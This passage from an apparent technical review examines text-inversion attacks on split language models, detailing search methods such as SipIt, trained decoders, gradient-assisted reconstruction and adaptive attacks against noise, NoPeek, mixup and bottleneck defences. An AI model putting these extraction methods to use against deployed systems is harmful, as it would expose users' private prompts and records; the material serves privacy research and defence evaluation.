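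Although only one text fits the states, an attacker still needs a way to find it. GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary entries, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts. SipIt, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, avoids trying them all by using causal attention. Each state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so once the attacker knows the earlier tokens, the only unknown affecting the next state is the token at that position.

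For each position, SipIt works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate token and add it to the text recovered so far.
2. Run this text through a copy of the model up to the layer under attack.
3. Compare the new state at the last position with the observed one.
4. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.

To recover "The river bank flooded", SipIt tries single tokens until "The" reproduces the first observed state. It then tries "The" followed by each candidate until "river" reproduces the second state. A 20-token text needs at most about a million checks, and SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose promising candidates.

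On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, which no decoder could have guessed from knowledge of language, so the information must have come from the hidden states.

SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, but that holds only if the attacker's copy of the model had unrounded weights. A copy with the same rounded weights could reproduce the observed states almost perfectly, so there would be little noise to tolerate.

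SipIt can also provably withstand a limited amount of noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same earlier text. If noise moves the observed state by less than Δ/2, the true token's state is still the closest, so SipIt can identify the token. This margin may be very small if two tokens produce similar states.

### What a falling curve measures

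Let X be the text and Sₙ the full set of hidden states after layer n. Their mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about the text that the states remove:

I(X; Sₙ) = H(X) − H(X | Sₙ)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the text X before seeing the states Sₙ, and H(X | Sₙ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If every text gives different states, no uncertainty remains, so in exact arithmetic the mutual information equals H(X) at every layer. A curve that falls with depth therefore measures extractable information, which is how much a particular kind of decoder can recover. The theorem also applies to a single state, which determines its own token and every earlier one.

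Encryption shows how large the difference can be. With a fixed key, different messages have different encrypted versions, so the encrypted text completely determines the original, but someone without the key still can't read it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that allows for this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For a chosen family of decoders, the usable information is

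(lowest average loss without the states) − (lowest average loss with the states)

Usable information equals mutual information if the family includes every possible function, and measures how much a linear map can extract if the family includes only linear maps. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, even though it can never increase mutual information. A later layer can therefore be easier to decode than an earlier one, as Shu and colleagues found with their generating decoder.

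The roughly 1.75 nats per token that Rep2Text's decoder extracted from a single state count as usable information, and a better decoder might have extracted more.

### What a decoder's accuracy proves

A high accuracy on unseen text does put a limit on how much information is missing. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an error rate into the greatest uncertainty that could remain. If a decoder is wrong with probability e and the vocabulary has V tokens, the average uncertainty about a token x given the hidden states h satisfies

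H(x | h) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂(V − 1)

The part before e log₂(V − 1) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The rest allows for the worst case, in which a wrong guess leaves every other token equally likely.

The GRU recovered about 84% of PIQA tokens from layer 6 of LLaMA2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000. An error rate of e = 0.16 limits the remaining uncertainty to 0.63 + 2.39, or about 3 bits per token. If word frequencies alone left 10 bits of uncertainty about each token, the hidden states would have to provide at least 7 of them. This calculation assumes that 84% of tokens were recovered in the correct positions, but the published score probably ignores order.

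The limit becomes much weaker as accuracy falls. At 50% accuracy, up to 8.5 bits of uncertainty could remain, and at 25%, up to 12. That is more than the 10 bits assumed at the start, so by this calculation a decoder with 25% accuracy might have learned nothing from the states. The decoder's average loss often gives a stricter limit, because it also depends on the probability the decoder gave the right token when its first choice was wrong.

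Fano's limit is also only a maximum for the uncertainty, which could be 3 bits or zero. The injectivity theorem implies that it is zero in exact arithmetic. Search attacks can show how close recovery comes to zero uncertainty in practice.

### Search attacks as a yardstick

If a search recovers text from hidden states that a decoder failed to decode, the decoder's failure can't be due to missing information. But a failed search doesn't prove that the information is missing, and neither does a failed decoder, as Yao and Li's results with UnSplit showed.

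Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, describe a search that also works from left to right and checks candidate tokens against the observed states. It first tries the tokens that a language model predicts are most likely to come next, which reduces the average number of candidates tried to about 100 per token. The language model affects only the order of the candidates, since the observed state determines which one the search accepts. The team had reported detailed results in a preprint, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), several months before SipIt appeared.

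An exact match isn't realistic even with identical weights, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and rounding makes the totals differ slightly each time. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a candidate if its state is close enough to the observed one, using a threshold they set for each layer from 50 other prompts. If no candidate is close enough, they take the nearest.

They tested the attack on 1,000 web passages of up to 50 tokens, using layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. It recovered every passage perfectly from all six layers of Gemma 2 2B and from the first four tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layers 21 and 26 of Llama, it recovered 99.9% and 99.7%. The few errors mostly involved newlines, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. In those cases, the search accepted a wrong token within the threshold before it reached the right one, which was usually closer. Checking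 the whole vocabulary would prevent this but take much more computation.

The search results barely change with depth. By contrast, Cunningham's MLP missed two thirds of tokens after eight layers of Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. The models and texts differ, but the search results make it very unlikely that most of the input is lost in such early layers.

### When the search itself gets stuck

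Dong and colleagues' white-box attacks adjust all positions at once instead of working from left to right. Embedding Recovery starts with blank input embeddings and uses gradients to change them until the hidden states they produce match the observed ones. It then chooses the vocabulary token closest to each embedding. The attack works well in shallow layers, but at layer 8 the gradients can reach about 10¹², which makes the search unstable.

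For deeper layers, they developed Token Basis Selection. It builds each embedding from a fixed set of 4,096 vectors and adjusts how much of each to use, which keeps the gradients stable. They tested both attacks on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using a Llama 2 model with 32 layers.

| Attack | Layer | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 87.9 | 6.1% |
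| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Token F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, although the later states can't contain more information about the text. The search must have used the available information better at layer 24. Dong and colleagues noticed that the search stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued to improve until about 30,000 at layer 24.

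Two searches can perform very differently on the same states. At layer 8, Embedding Recovery has the higher token F1 of the two, but it adds stray tokens, so it recovers far fewer prompts exactly. In one output, "2/2/2017" became "två017", and "två" is Swedish for "two".

When a search covers all positions at once, one wrong token doesn't ruin everything after it. With careful settings, Token Basis Selection reached a token F1 of 97.9 on the 25 longest questions to mental-health counsellors, using the middle layer of Llama 3. It also reached 86.9 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens. It didn't recover any of the long prompts in these tests perfectly. In one, the search returned "boyfriend" for "friend", although "friend" was the third-closest token to the embedding it had found.

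Some models are easier to search than others. Token Basis Selection perfectly recovered 64% of the longest prompts in a coding dataset from Qwen2.5-Coder, but 13% from the general-purpose Qwen2.5. Both models have 28 layers and the same width. Dong and colleagues suggest that Qwen models are generally easier to invert than Llama 3 because they add a constant inside their attention layers, but the researchers didn't test this by removing the constant.

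### Near misses in GPT-2's last layer

Słowikowski and Majewski attacked the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where Ramesh and colleagues' decoder appeared to recover nothing. Like SipIt, their search works from left to right. At each position, it adjusts an embedding that need not belong to a real token until the resulting state matches the observed one, then checks vocabulary tokens, starting with the nearest. SipIt instead checks real tokens throughout its search.

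They tried several limits on the number of adjustments and on how many nearby tokens to check.

| Maximum adjustments | Maximum tokens checked | Ten-token prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Every row uses states from the same layer, so most of the failures with the smaller limits came from stopping the search too early. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to checking more tokens. More adjustments also helped, since raising their number to 2,000 while still checking only 2,000 tokens gave an exact-match rate of about 84%.

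With the middle settings, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began with a space, which in GPT-2 usually marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the errors to the crowded embeddings of function words such as "the" and "of", which accounted for the most errors. But most tokens in English text begin with a space, and "the" is the most common word, so these tokens would account for the most errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. Dividing each token's errors by the number of times it occurs would test the explanation.

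The search can also check its result without the original text. After choosing a token, it runs that token through the model and measures the remaining difference from the observed state. For correctly recovered prompts, the total difference stays around 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token makes the total jump, and by the end of the prompt the totals for right and wrong recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude. An attacker with the model's weights could check a trained decoder's output in the same way.

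Słowikowski and Majewski also ran the SipIt code on 100 of their prompts. It recovered all of them from the last layer and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 31 seconds for their own method at its slowest settings.

### Starting a search from a decoder's guess

A search is more likely to succeed if it starts near the right answer, and a decoder can provide that starting point. Chen and colleagues' full attack, called BiSR, first runs the GRU and then improves its output in two ways.

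The attack uses the gradients that the client sends to the server during training. These depend on the correct next tokens, which are the private text. The attacker runs the output of the server's layers through a copy of the client's final layers and calculates the gradients that would result if the GRU's guess were the correct text. The attacker then adjusts the guess to bring these gradients closer to the real ones. For LLaMA2, this takes 18 steps.

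BiSR then converts the improved guess into embeddings and runs them through a copy of the client's early layers. Over 800 steps, it adjusts the embeddings so that their hidden states point in the same direction as the observed ones. It then picks the token nearest to each embedding. The table shows ROUGE-L for LLaMA2 with the GRU alone, with each improvement added separately, and with both.

| Text | GRU alone | With gradients | With state matching | With both |
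|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 82.83 | 89.34 | 92.30 | 95.84 |
| Code | 65.08 | 83.02 | 86.93 | 92.62 |
| Maths problems | 85.37 | 90.82 | 94.59 | 95.98 |
| Wikipedia | 95.90 | 96.31 | 98.09 | 98.49 |
| Sensitive details in news | 95.66 | 96.80 | 98.70 | 99.64 |

The scores with both improvements include information from gradients, so only the state-matching column shows what the hidden states contain. State matching removes 55% of the GRU's shortfall on PIQA and 63% on code, so at least that much of the missing text was still in the states. The gain is largest on code, which was least like the GRU's training text, because the search doesn't need to have seen similar examples.

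An older search that didn't start from the GRU's guess scored only 57.9 on PIQA and 54.0 on code. Chen and colleagues attribute much of BiSR's success to its better start, but the older search also represented tokens and measured distance differently, so the start may not explain the whole difference.

For GPT2-large, gradients add little once the attacker has matched the states. On PIQA, the GRU's score rises from 78.4 to 92.3 with state matching, and to 92.6 with state matching and gradients together.

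### Almost every token but few whole documents

The attack that recovered 94.20% of GPT-2's tokens also combines a decoder (a linear map) with a search (beam search). Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, count how many complete documents this attack recovers and measure how much gradients help.

The linear map, fitted on 32 public documents, proposes 32 tokens for each position in a private document. The beam search extends the two best partial texts with every proposed token and keeps the two results whose hidden states best match the observed ones. An attacker who also has the gradients replaces half of the 32 proposals with tokens inferred from them. The gradient at each position contains information about the next token because the model predicts that token there.

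The attacker's copy has either GPT-2's public weights or the client's exact weights after training. The table shows the percentages of tokens and of whole documents recovered from 256 private documents.

| Split after layer | Weights | Tokens, states only | Tokens, with gradients | Documents, states only | Documents, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.4 | 98.3 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
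| 3 | Exact | 97.8 | 98.7 | 51.4 | 66.1 |
| 6 | Public | 94.2 | 97.4 | 13.7 | 37.8 |
| 6 | Exact | 94.8 | 98.3 | 20.2 | 58.6 |

With public weights at layer 6, adding gradients raises token recovery from 94.20% to 97.37%. This corrects about 55% of the remaining wrong tokens and nearly triples the number of documents recovered perfectly. When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker gradients from a different document, token recovery fell slightly below 94.20%, so the improvement comes from information about the text and not from trying a more varied list of tokens.

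Errors are unusually common at the first token, which has no earlier position whose gradient could help. At layer 6 with public weights, the first token was wrong in 47% of reconstructions without gradients and 46% with them. It accounted for about a quarter of all wrong tokens without gradients and more than half with them. In about a third of the first-token errors, the only mistake was a leading space, which makes no difference to a reader. The errors may be partly due to the linear map having only 32 first tokens to learn from, one per public document. Fixing them could raise document recovery sharply without changing token recovery much.

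### Cost and access

A trained decoder needs the target model's early layers only to prepare its training examples. Once trained, it can decode any amount of text with one pass through a small network. A search has to run those layers again for every text, often many times per token.

| Attack | Work for each new text | Reported time per token | Weights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU decoder | One pass through the GRU | Not reported | Public |
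| BiSR state matching | GRU, then 800 steps on the whole text | Not reported | Public |
| Linear map and beam search, GPT-2 | Up to 64 checks per token | Not reported separately | Public or exact |
| Thomas and colleagues' search | About 100 checks per token | About 2.4 seconds | Exact |
| SipIt, 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B | About 270 checks per token | About 55 seconds | Exact |
| Słowikowski and Majewski's search, GPT-2 | Up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 checks per token | 10 to 31 seconds | Exact |
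| Token Basis Selection | Up to 50,000 steps on the whole text | Not reported | Exact |

The times come from different computers and models, so they show only rough scale. Comparing the number of weights used is fairer. With LLaMA2 split after layer 6, checking one candidate token uses about 1.2 billion weights, even if the attacker saves the results for earlier tokens, while a GRU pass uses 11.5 million. One hundred checks per token therefore take about 10,000 times as much computation as the GRU.

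Search time matters most to an attacker who collects a lot of traffic. At 2.4 seconds per token, a million tokens would take 28 days on one machine. The attacker could decode everything with the GRU first and search only for the texts that look valuable. Searching is also harder on larger models. Dong and colleagues report that attacking a 70-billion-parameter model took seven times as long as attacking a small one and needed ten times as much memory.

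A search also depends more on having the right weights. Politis and Pappas gave SipIt 128 attempts per token on a copy of GPT-2 that the client had trained on 128 short documents. At layer 6, SipIt recovered 98.1% of tokens with the client's exact weights and 95.2% with the public ones. The linear map and beam search lost only 0.6 points from the same change, though SipIt still recovered slightly more tokens with either set of weights. A larger change in weights can cancel that advantage, as it did when Dong and colleagues used Llama 3 to search for text processed by Llama 3.1.

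The evidence for BiSR's state matching is mixed. After the client had fine-tuned its layers for 24,000 steps, matching states through the original weights lowered ROUGE-L on PIQA from the GRU's 82.6 to 80.2, but on Vicuna it raised the score from 82.3 to 95.7. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difference. With no earlier fine-tuning, the same test gave 82.9 for state matching, while the main comparison gave 92.3 for what appears to be the same set-up. This gap makes it hard to say how much drift this kind of search can tolerate.

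## Decoders against noise and other defences

In most of the attacks so far, the client sent its hidden states unaltered. A client can also disturb the states before sending them, or retrain its layers so that the states reveal less about the text. The server's layers must still process these states, so a disturbance that makes a decoder less accurate is likely to make the target model less accurate too. A decoder can also learn to handle disturbed states if it is trained on enough of them.

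### How the defences work

Embedding noise acts at the very start of the model. The client adds a random vector z to each token's embedding, with probability density

p(z) ∝ exp(−ε|z|)

and then replaces the result with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. A smaller ε means more noise. Chen and colleagues describe the strength as ε′ = ε/n, where n is the model's width. The average length of z is then 1/ε′. At their strongest setting, ε′ = 0.1, the length is 10, which comes to about 0.16 in any one of LLaMA2's 4,096 dimensions.

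The last step always picks a real token, so the target model processes ordinary text with some tokens replaced. A decoder that read the hidden states perfectly would return this altered text. To recover the original, the decoder must also guess which token each substitute replaced.

State noise goes on the hidden states themselves. The client scales down any state h whose largest number exceeds a limit G, then adds noise from a Laplace distribution to every number:

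h′ = h / max(1, maxᵢ|hᵢ|/G) + Laplace(Δ/ε)

Δ is the largest change in the state that a change of text can cause. The method comes from differential privacy, which guarantees that swapping one text for another changes the probability of any observed state by a factor of at most e^ε. With the G of 2,000 that Chen and colleagues use, even their strongest setting has an ε of 8,000. A bound of e⁸⁰⁰⁰ is too loose to guarantee any protection in practice, so the only way to measure how well this noise protects the text is to test it against attacks.

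NoPeek adds no noise. It changes what the client's layers learn during fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + α × DCOR(x, h)

DCOR is the distance correlation between the inputs x and the hidden states h. It is high when inputs that are far apart also have states that are far apart, and the penalty pushes the layers to weaken that link. A larger α gives more weight to the penalty and less to the task.

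Secret mixup, which Politis and Pappas tested on GPT-2, blends each hidden state with a decoy:

h′ = 0.75h + 0.25h_decoy

The decoys are real hidden states from earlier training data in the same run. The gradient g′ that the server returns then reflects the decoy as well as the true text. The client therefore runs the decoy through the model separately and subtracts its share:

g = (g′ − 0.25g_decoy) / 0.75

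This correction would be exact if the server's layers were linear. They aren't, so some error remains in every training step.

### Training a decoder on disturbed states

Fine-tuning under noise is similar to training a decoder under noise, because in both a network learns to predict tokens from noisy states that come from nearly the same early layers. Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the server's layers can learn to predict tokens despite the noise, a decoder can too. On GPT2-large, they trained GRUs at several levels of embedding noise and found that a GRU did better the closer its training noise was to the client's.

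An attacker may not know the client's noise level, so they also built a mixture-of-experts decoder from several GRUs, each 256 wide and trained at a single level. These GRUs are the experts. A gating network computes a weight aₖ for each expert from the incoming states. If sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is expert k's vector at position t, the scores are

yₜ = W(Σₖ aₖ sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) + b

The attacker first trains each expert separately on the altered news, with its own level of noise, then freezes the experts and trains the gate on states with random amounts of noise, so that it learns which experts suit which states. For embedding noise, Chen and colleagues used four experts, one without noise and the others at ε′ of 0.38, 0.21 and 0.08. They tested the decoder at seven other levels, so the gate had to combine experts that hadn't been trained at the level being tested.

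Training a decoder directly on states with heavy noise proved difficult. For state noise, the attacker therefore read the hidden states after layer 9, which the server computes anyway, although the client's part ended at layer 6. The server's layers learn to reduce the noise during fine-tuning, so these deeper states are easier to decode even though they hold no extra information about the text.

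Because NoPeek adds no random noise that the attacker could imitate, the attacker fine-tuned copies of the target on the altered news with the same penalty and trained the experts on hidden states from those copies. Training the gate took another 20 fine-tuned copies. The decoder's input was the hidden states from layer 8 of GPT2-large.

### What training on noise recovers

The table compares the mixture with a plain GRU trained without noise. The scores are ROUGE-L out of 100 on PIQA. The NoPeek rows are for GPT2-large and the rest are for LLaMA2-chat-7B, so perplexities in the NoPeek rows can't be compared with those in the other rows.

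| Defence | Strength | Plain GRU | Mixture | Target's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise | Weakest (ε′ = 0.4) | 74.73 | 80.96 | 31.8 |
| Embedding noise | ε′ = 0.2 | 50.29 | 72.56 | 48.4 |
| Embedding noise | Strongest (ε′ = 0.1) | 28.34 | 52.31 | 138.9 |
| State noise | Weakest (ε/G = 7) | 31.58 | 55.13 | 31.8 |
| State noise | ε/G = 5.5 | 18.97 | 45.75 | 49.4 |
| State noise | Strongest (ε/G = 4) | 7.64 | 26.67 | 269.1 |
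| NoPeek | Weakest (α = 10) | 59.45 | 63.74 | 5.3 |
| NoPeek | α = 70 | 32.88 | 39.53 | 51.4 |
| NoPeek | Strongest (α = 130) | 7.19 | 17.79 | 93.1 |

The mixture beats the plain GRU in every row, so a defence tested only on a decoder trained without noise looks stronger than it is. At the middle level of embedding noise, the defence appears to hide half of the text when tested with the plain GRU, but the mixture still scores 73 on the same text.

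The weakest embedding noise gives particularly little protection for the damage it does to the model. LLaMA2's perplexity on PIQA was 15.7 in a separate test without any defence, so this noise roughly doubled it. Even with the noise, the mixture scored only about 2 points lower than a plain GRU does on clean states.

State noise protects text far better than embedding noise at the same perplexity. At their weakest settings, both gave the target a perplexity of 31.8, but the mixture scored 81 under embedding noise and 55 under state noise. At a perplexity of about 49, it scored 73 and 46. One likely reason is that embedding noise leaves many tokens unchanged, so the states show those tokens as clearly as they would without noise, while state noise alters every position.

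The table doesn't show that a mixture is necessary. The mixture has several times as many recurrent weights as one GRU. One GRU trained on random noise levels might do nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include that. Under state noise and NoPeek, some of the mixture's lead may also come from reading a deeper layer.

Noise hurts search attacks more than it hurts trained decoders. Under the strongest embedding noise, using the gradients raised the mixture's score from 52 to 72, but matching the hidden states afterwards lowered it to 42, because the text that matches the observed states under this defence contains the substitutes. Matching also lowered the score at every strength of state noise. Using the gradients still raised the mixture's score from 27 to 56 at the strongest state noise, so a client that adds noise only to the states it sends is still exposed through the gradients.

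The NoPeek results call for more caution because the attacker's simulated copies were trained on news and the client's layers on PIQA, so the penalty may have changed the two in different ways. This could explain why the mixture gains least against NoPeek at the weaker settings. An attacker with better copies might recover more text.

### Noise aimed at unimportant directions

A client could put most of the noise where it does the least damage to the target's predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* tests this with Gaussian noise, mostly against attackers who try to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. This is a demanding test of a defence because picking from a list is much easier than reconstructing the text.

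One defence for Mistral 7B added noise to only 128 of the hidden state's 4,096 directions. An attacker who chose the candidate with the closest hidden state was right 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other designs that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. But an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed could ignore those 128 directions and compare the rest of the state, which had no noise, and this attacker was right every time. The apparent 13-fold improvement came entirely from testing against an attacker who hadn't adapted to the defence.

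The paper then covers 1,536 combinations of noise design, strength and layer, across 32 layers in five models. A combination counts as moderately useful if the model's top prediction for the next token stays the same at least half the time. It counts as moderately private if the best attacker finds the right prompt among 50,000 at most half the time. No combination met both conditions, even with the usefulness threshold lowered to 20%. At 10%, only three did, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

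A proof in the same paper is consistent with this result. It shows that, for a fixed limit on damage to predictions, there is always some direction in which Gaussian noise leaves two states easy to tell apart, and that the problem gets worse as the model gets wider. The proof allows for differences between states that real prompts may never produce, so it doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 combinations failed.

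The most private design treats each of the d numbers in a hidden state separately. Its variances are

σᵢ² = 2K / (d Fᵢᵢ)

where Fᵢᵢ measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in number i. Less important numbers get more noise, and each adds the same K/d to the total expected damage, K. At high strength, this was the only design that held every attacker to a success rate of 0.1% or less at all 32 layers.

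It also stopped the inverter that had recovered 94% of GPT-2 passages from clean states. The inverter was retrained on each kind of noise, which made the test fair in one respect.

| Noise on GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Passages recovered exactly | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every direction | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Scaled by importance | 0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use the same nominal strength, a σ of 5, but very different amounts of noise. The scaled design divides by Fᵢᵢ, which averages about 0.00026 in a GPT of the same width trained from scratch for the paper. With that average, the formula would make the scaled noise at least 60 times as large as the equal noise. The threshold results imply that the scaled design changed the model's top prediction more than 80% of the time at this strength. The table therefore shows that enough noise defeats the inverter,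 but not that scaling the noise gives more privacy for the same disruption to the model's predictions.

The paper's alternative is to redesign the model. In its split-memory transformer, the next-token scores depend directly on only 64 or 128 numbers in each state, and the rest serve as memory that can tolerate more noise. This design reached moderate utility and privacy together, but the 90-million-parameter versions had a training-task loss 1.57 to 1.85 nats higher than that of an ordinary GPT of the same size, which means roughly five or six times the perplexity.

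### Decoys that protect documents but not words

Politis and Pappas ran attacks on 32-token documents with and without secret mixup. The best attack rebuilt about two thirds of the documents exactly without the defence, but none rebuilt more than 1.48% with it. The attacks recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens despite the defence.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because, if errors were independent, accuracy in that range would mean recovering only 0.3% to 4% of 32-token texts perfectly, even though a reader could still follow nearly everything.

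How much attackers recover also depends on the kind of word. With the defence, they recovered 48% to 66% of names, down from 67% to 97% without it, but still recovered 94% to 96.5% of numbers. A client with medical or financial records might care about the numbers as much as the names. The defence raised GPT-2's perplexity by 32% with the split after layer 3 and by 27% with the split after layer 6.

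These figures are a minimum, as Politis and Pappas say, because they didn't adapt their attacks to the defence. An attacker could blend public states with random decoys in the same proportions and fit the linear map on the blends. The attacker could also try to subtract the decoys, because each one comes from earlier training data, much of which the attacker may already have reconstructed.

In their second experiment, a linear map did little better than always guessing the most common token when GPT-2's hidden states were rounded to four bits. The map was apparently trained on unrounded states, so it's similarly unclear how well rounding would protect against a map trained on rounded ones.

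### Defences that learn what to hide

*VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests nine defences against five attacks. Three of the attacks recover the input text and two recover the labels. Some defences add noise, set most of the numbers in a state to zero, or replace words before the model reads them. Others train an extra network on the client's side to disguise the states while still allowing the model to do its task.

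The learned defences generally did better. The leader was MID, which passes each state h through a random bottleneck. One network turns h into a list of means μ and spreads σ, the client draws random numbers z = μ + σ·noise, and another network turns z back into a state for the server. Training adds a penalty on how much information passes through:

penalty = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, because z is then the same random noise whatever the text.

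The rankings combine privacy and task performance in one score, where 1 is best. On two sentence-classification tasks with BERT, six versions of MID that differed only in the weight of the penalty took the first six places. Raising the weight 50,000-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.5, increased the score against text recovery only from 0.918 to 0.935 on one task and from 0.945 to 0.946 on the other. If removing information were the main source of protection, a much larger penalty should have helped more. Perhaps the bottleneck works largely by changing how states encode the text, which defeats attacks built for the original encoding.

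Among the simpler defences in the benchmark, replacing words did little harm to performance when the model judged a review's sentiment, but a lot when it had to write answers or code, which depend on the exact input. Keeping more layers on the client, up to five, improved the balance between privacy and performance, especially for noise-based defences.

In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) tested several of the same defences against a stronger attack on both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The attack starts with a trained decoder's guess at the prompt and a guess at the answer, obtained by running the original final layers on the server's output. It then refines both by searching in blocks of 50 tokens. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on questions about finance. Recovery is measured by BLEU, averaged over prompts and answers, and task performance by METEOR.

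| Defence | Recovery | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.527 |
| State noise | 0.850 | 0.533 |
| Most numbers set to zero | 0.649 | 0.527 |
| Word replacement (SanText) | 0.805 | 0.431 |
| MID | 0.023 | 0.497 |
| ADMI | 0.014 | 0.515 |

ADMI, the researchers' own defence, extends MID with an adapter and a penalty that moves the client's final layers away from their original weights, so the server can no longer use the original layers to predict the answers. State noise does badly partly because it was too weak to affect the task, and partly because noise near the input does little to hide the answers.

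ADMI wasn't always ahead. With Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, it left a recovery score of 0.27, while MID left 0.14.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* that noise can't protect private text during fine-tuning. A server with a copy of the final layers can use its own output to predict the text, and because the model is being trained to make the same predictions, noise strong enough to ruin them would also ruin the training. This conflict is real, but the argument overstates how much text leaks through prediction alone. An undefended LLaMA2 with a perplexity of 15.7 on PIQA typically gives the true next token a probability of only about 6%, which is far too low to recover the text exactly.

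The PrivPair defence uses two small networks that stay on the client. One disguises the hidden states before the client sends them to the server, and the other corrects the states the server returns. The server's output is therefore no longer valid input for its copy of the final layers.

Adapting to a learned disguise is harder than adapting to noise. An attacker can imitate NoPeek because the client's layers and the attacker's copy start from the same public weights. But two bottlenecks or disguises trained from different random starting points may encode the same text quite differently, so a decoder trained on one may fail on the other. In the 2026 study by Gu and colleagues, the attacker has the client's original layers and about 50 sample texts, but not the trained bottleneck. A tougher test would let the attacker train a decoder on some pairs of known text and disguised states from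 the client itself, for example from public passages the client had processed.
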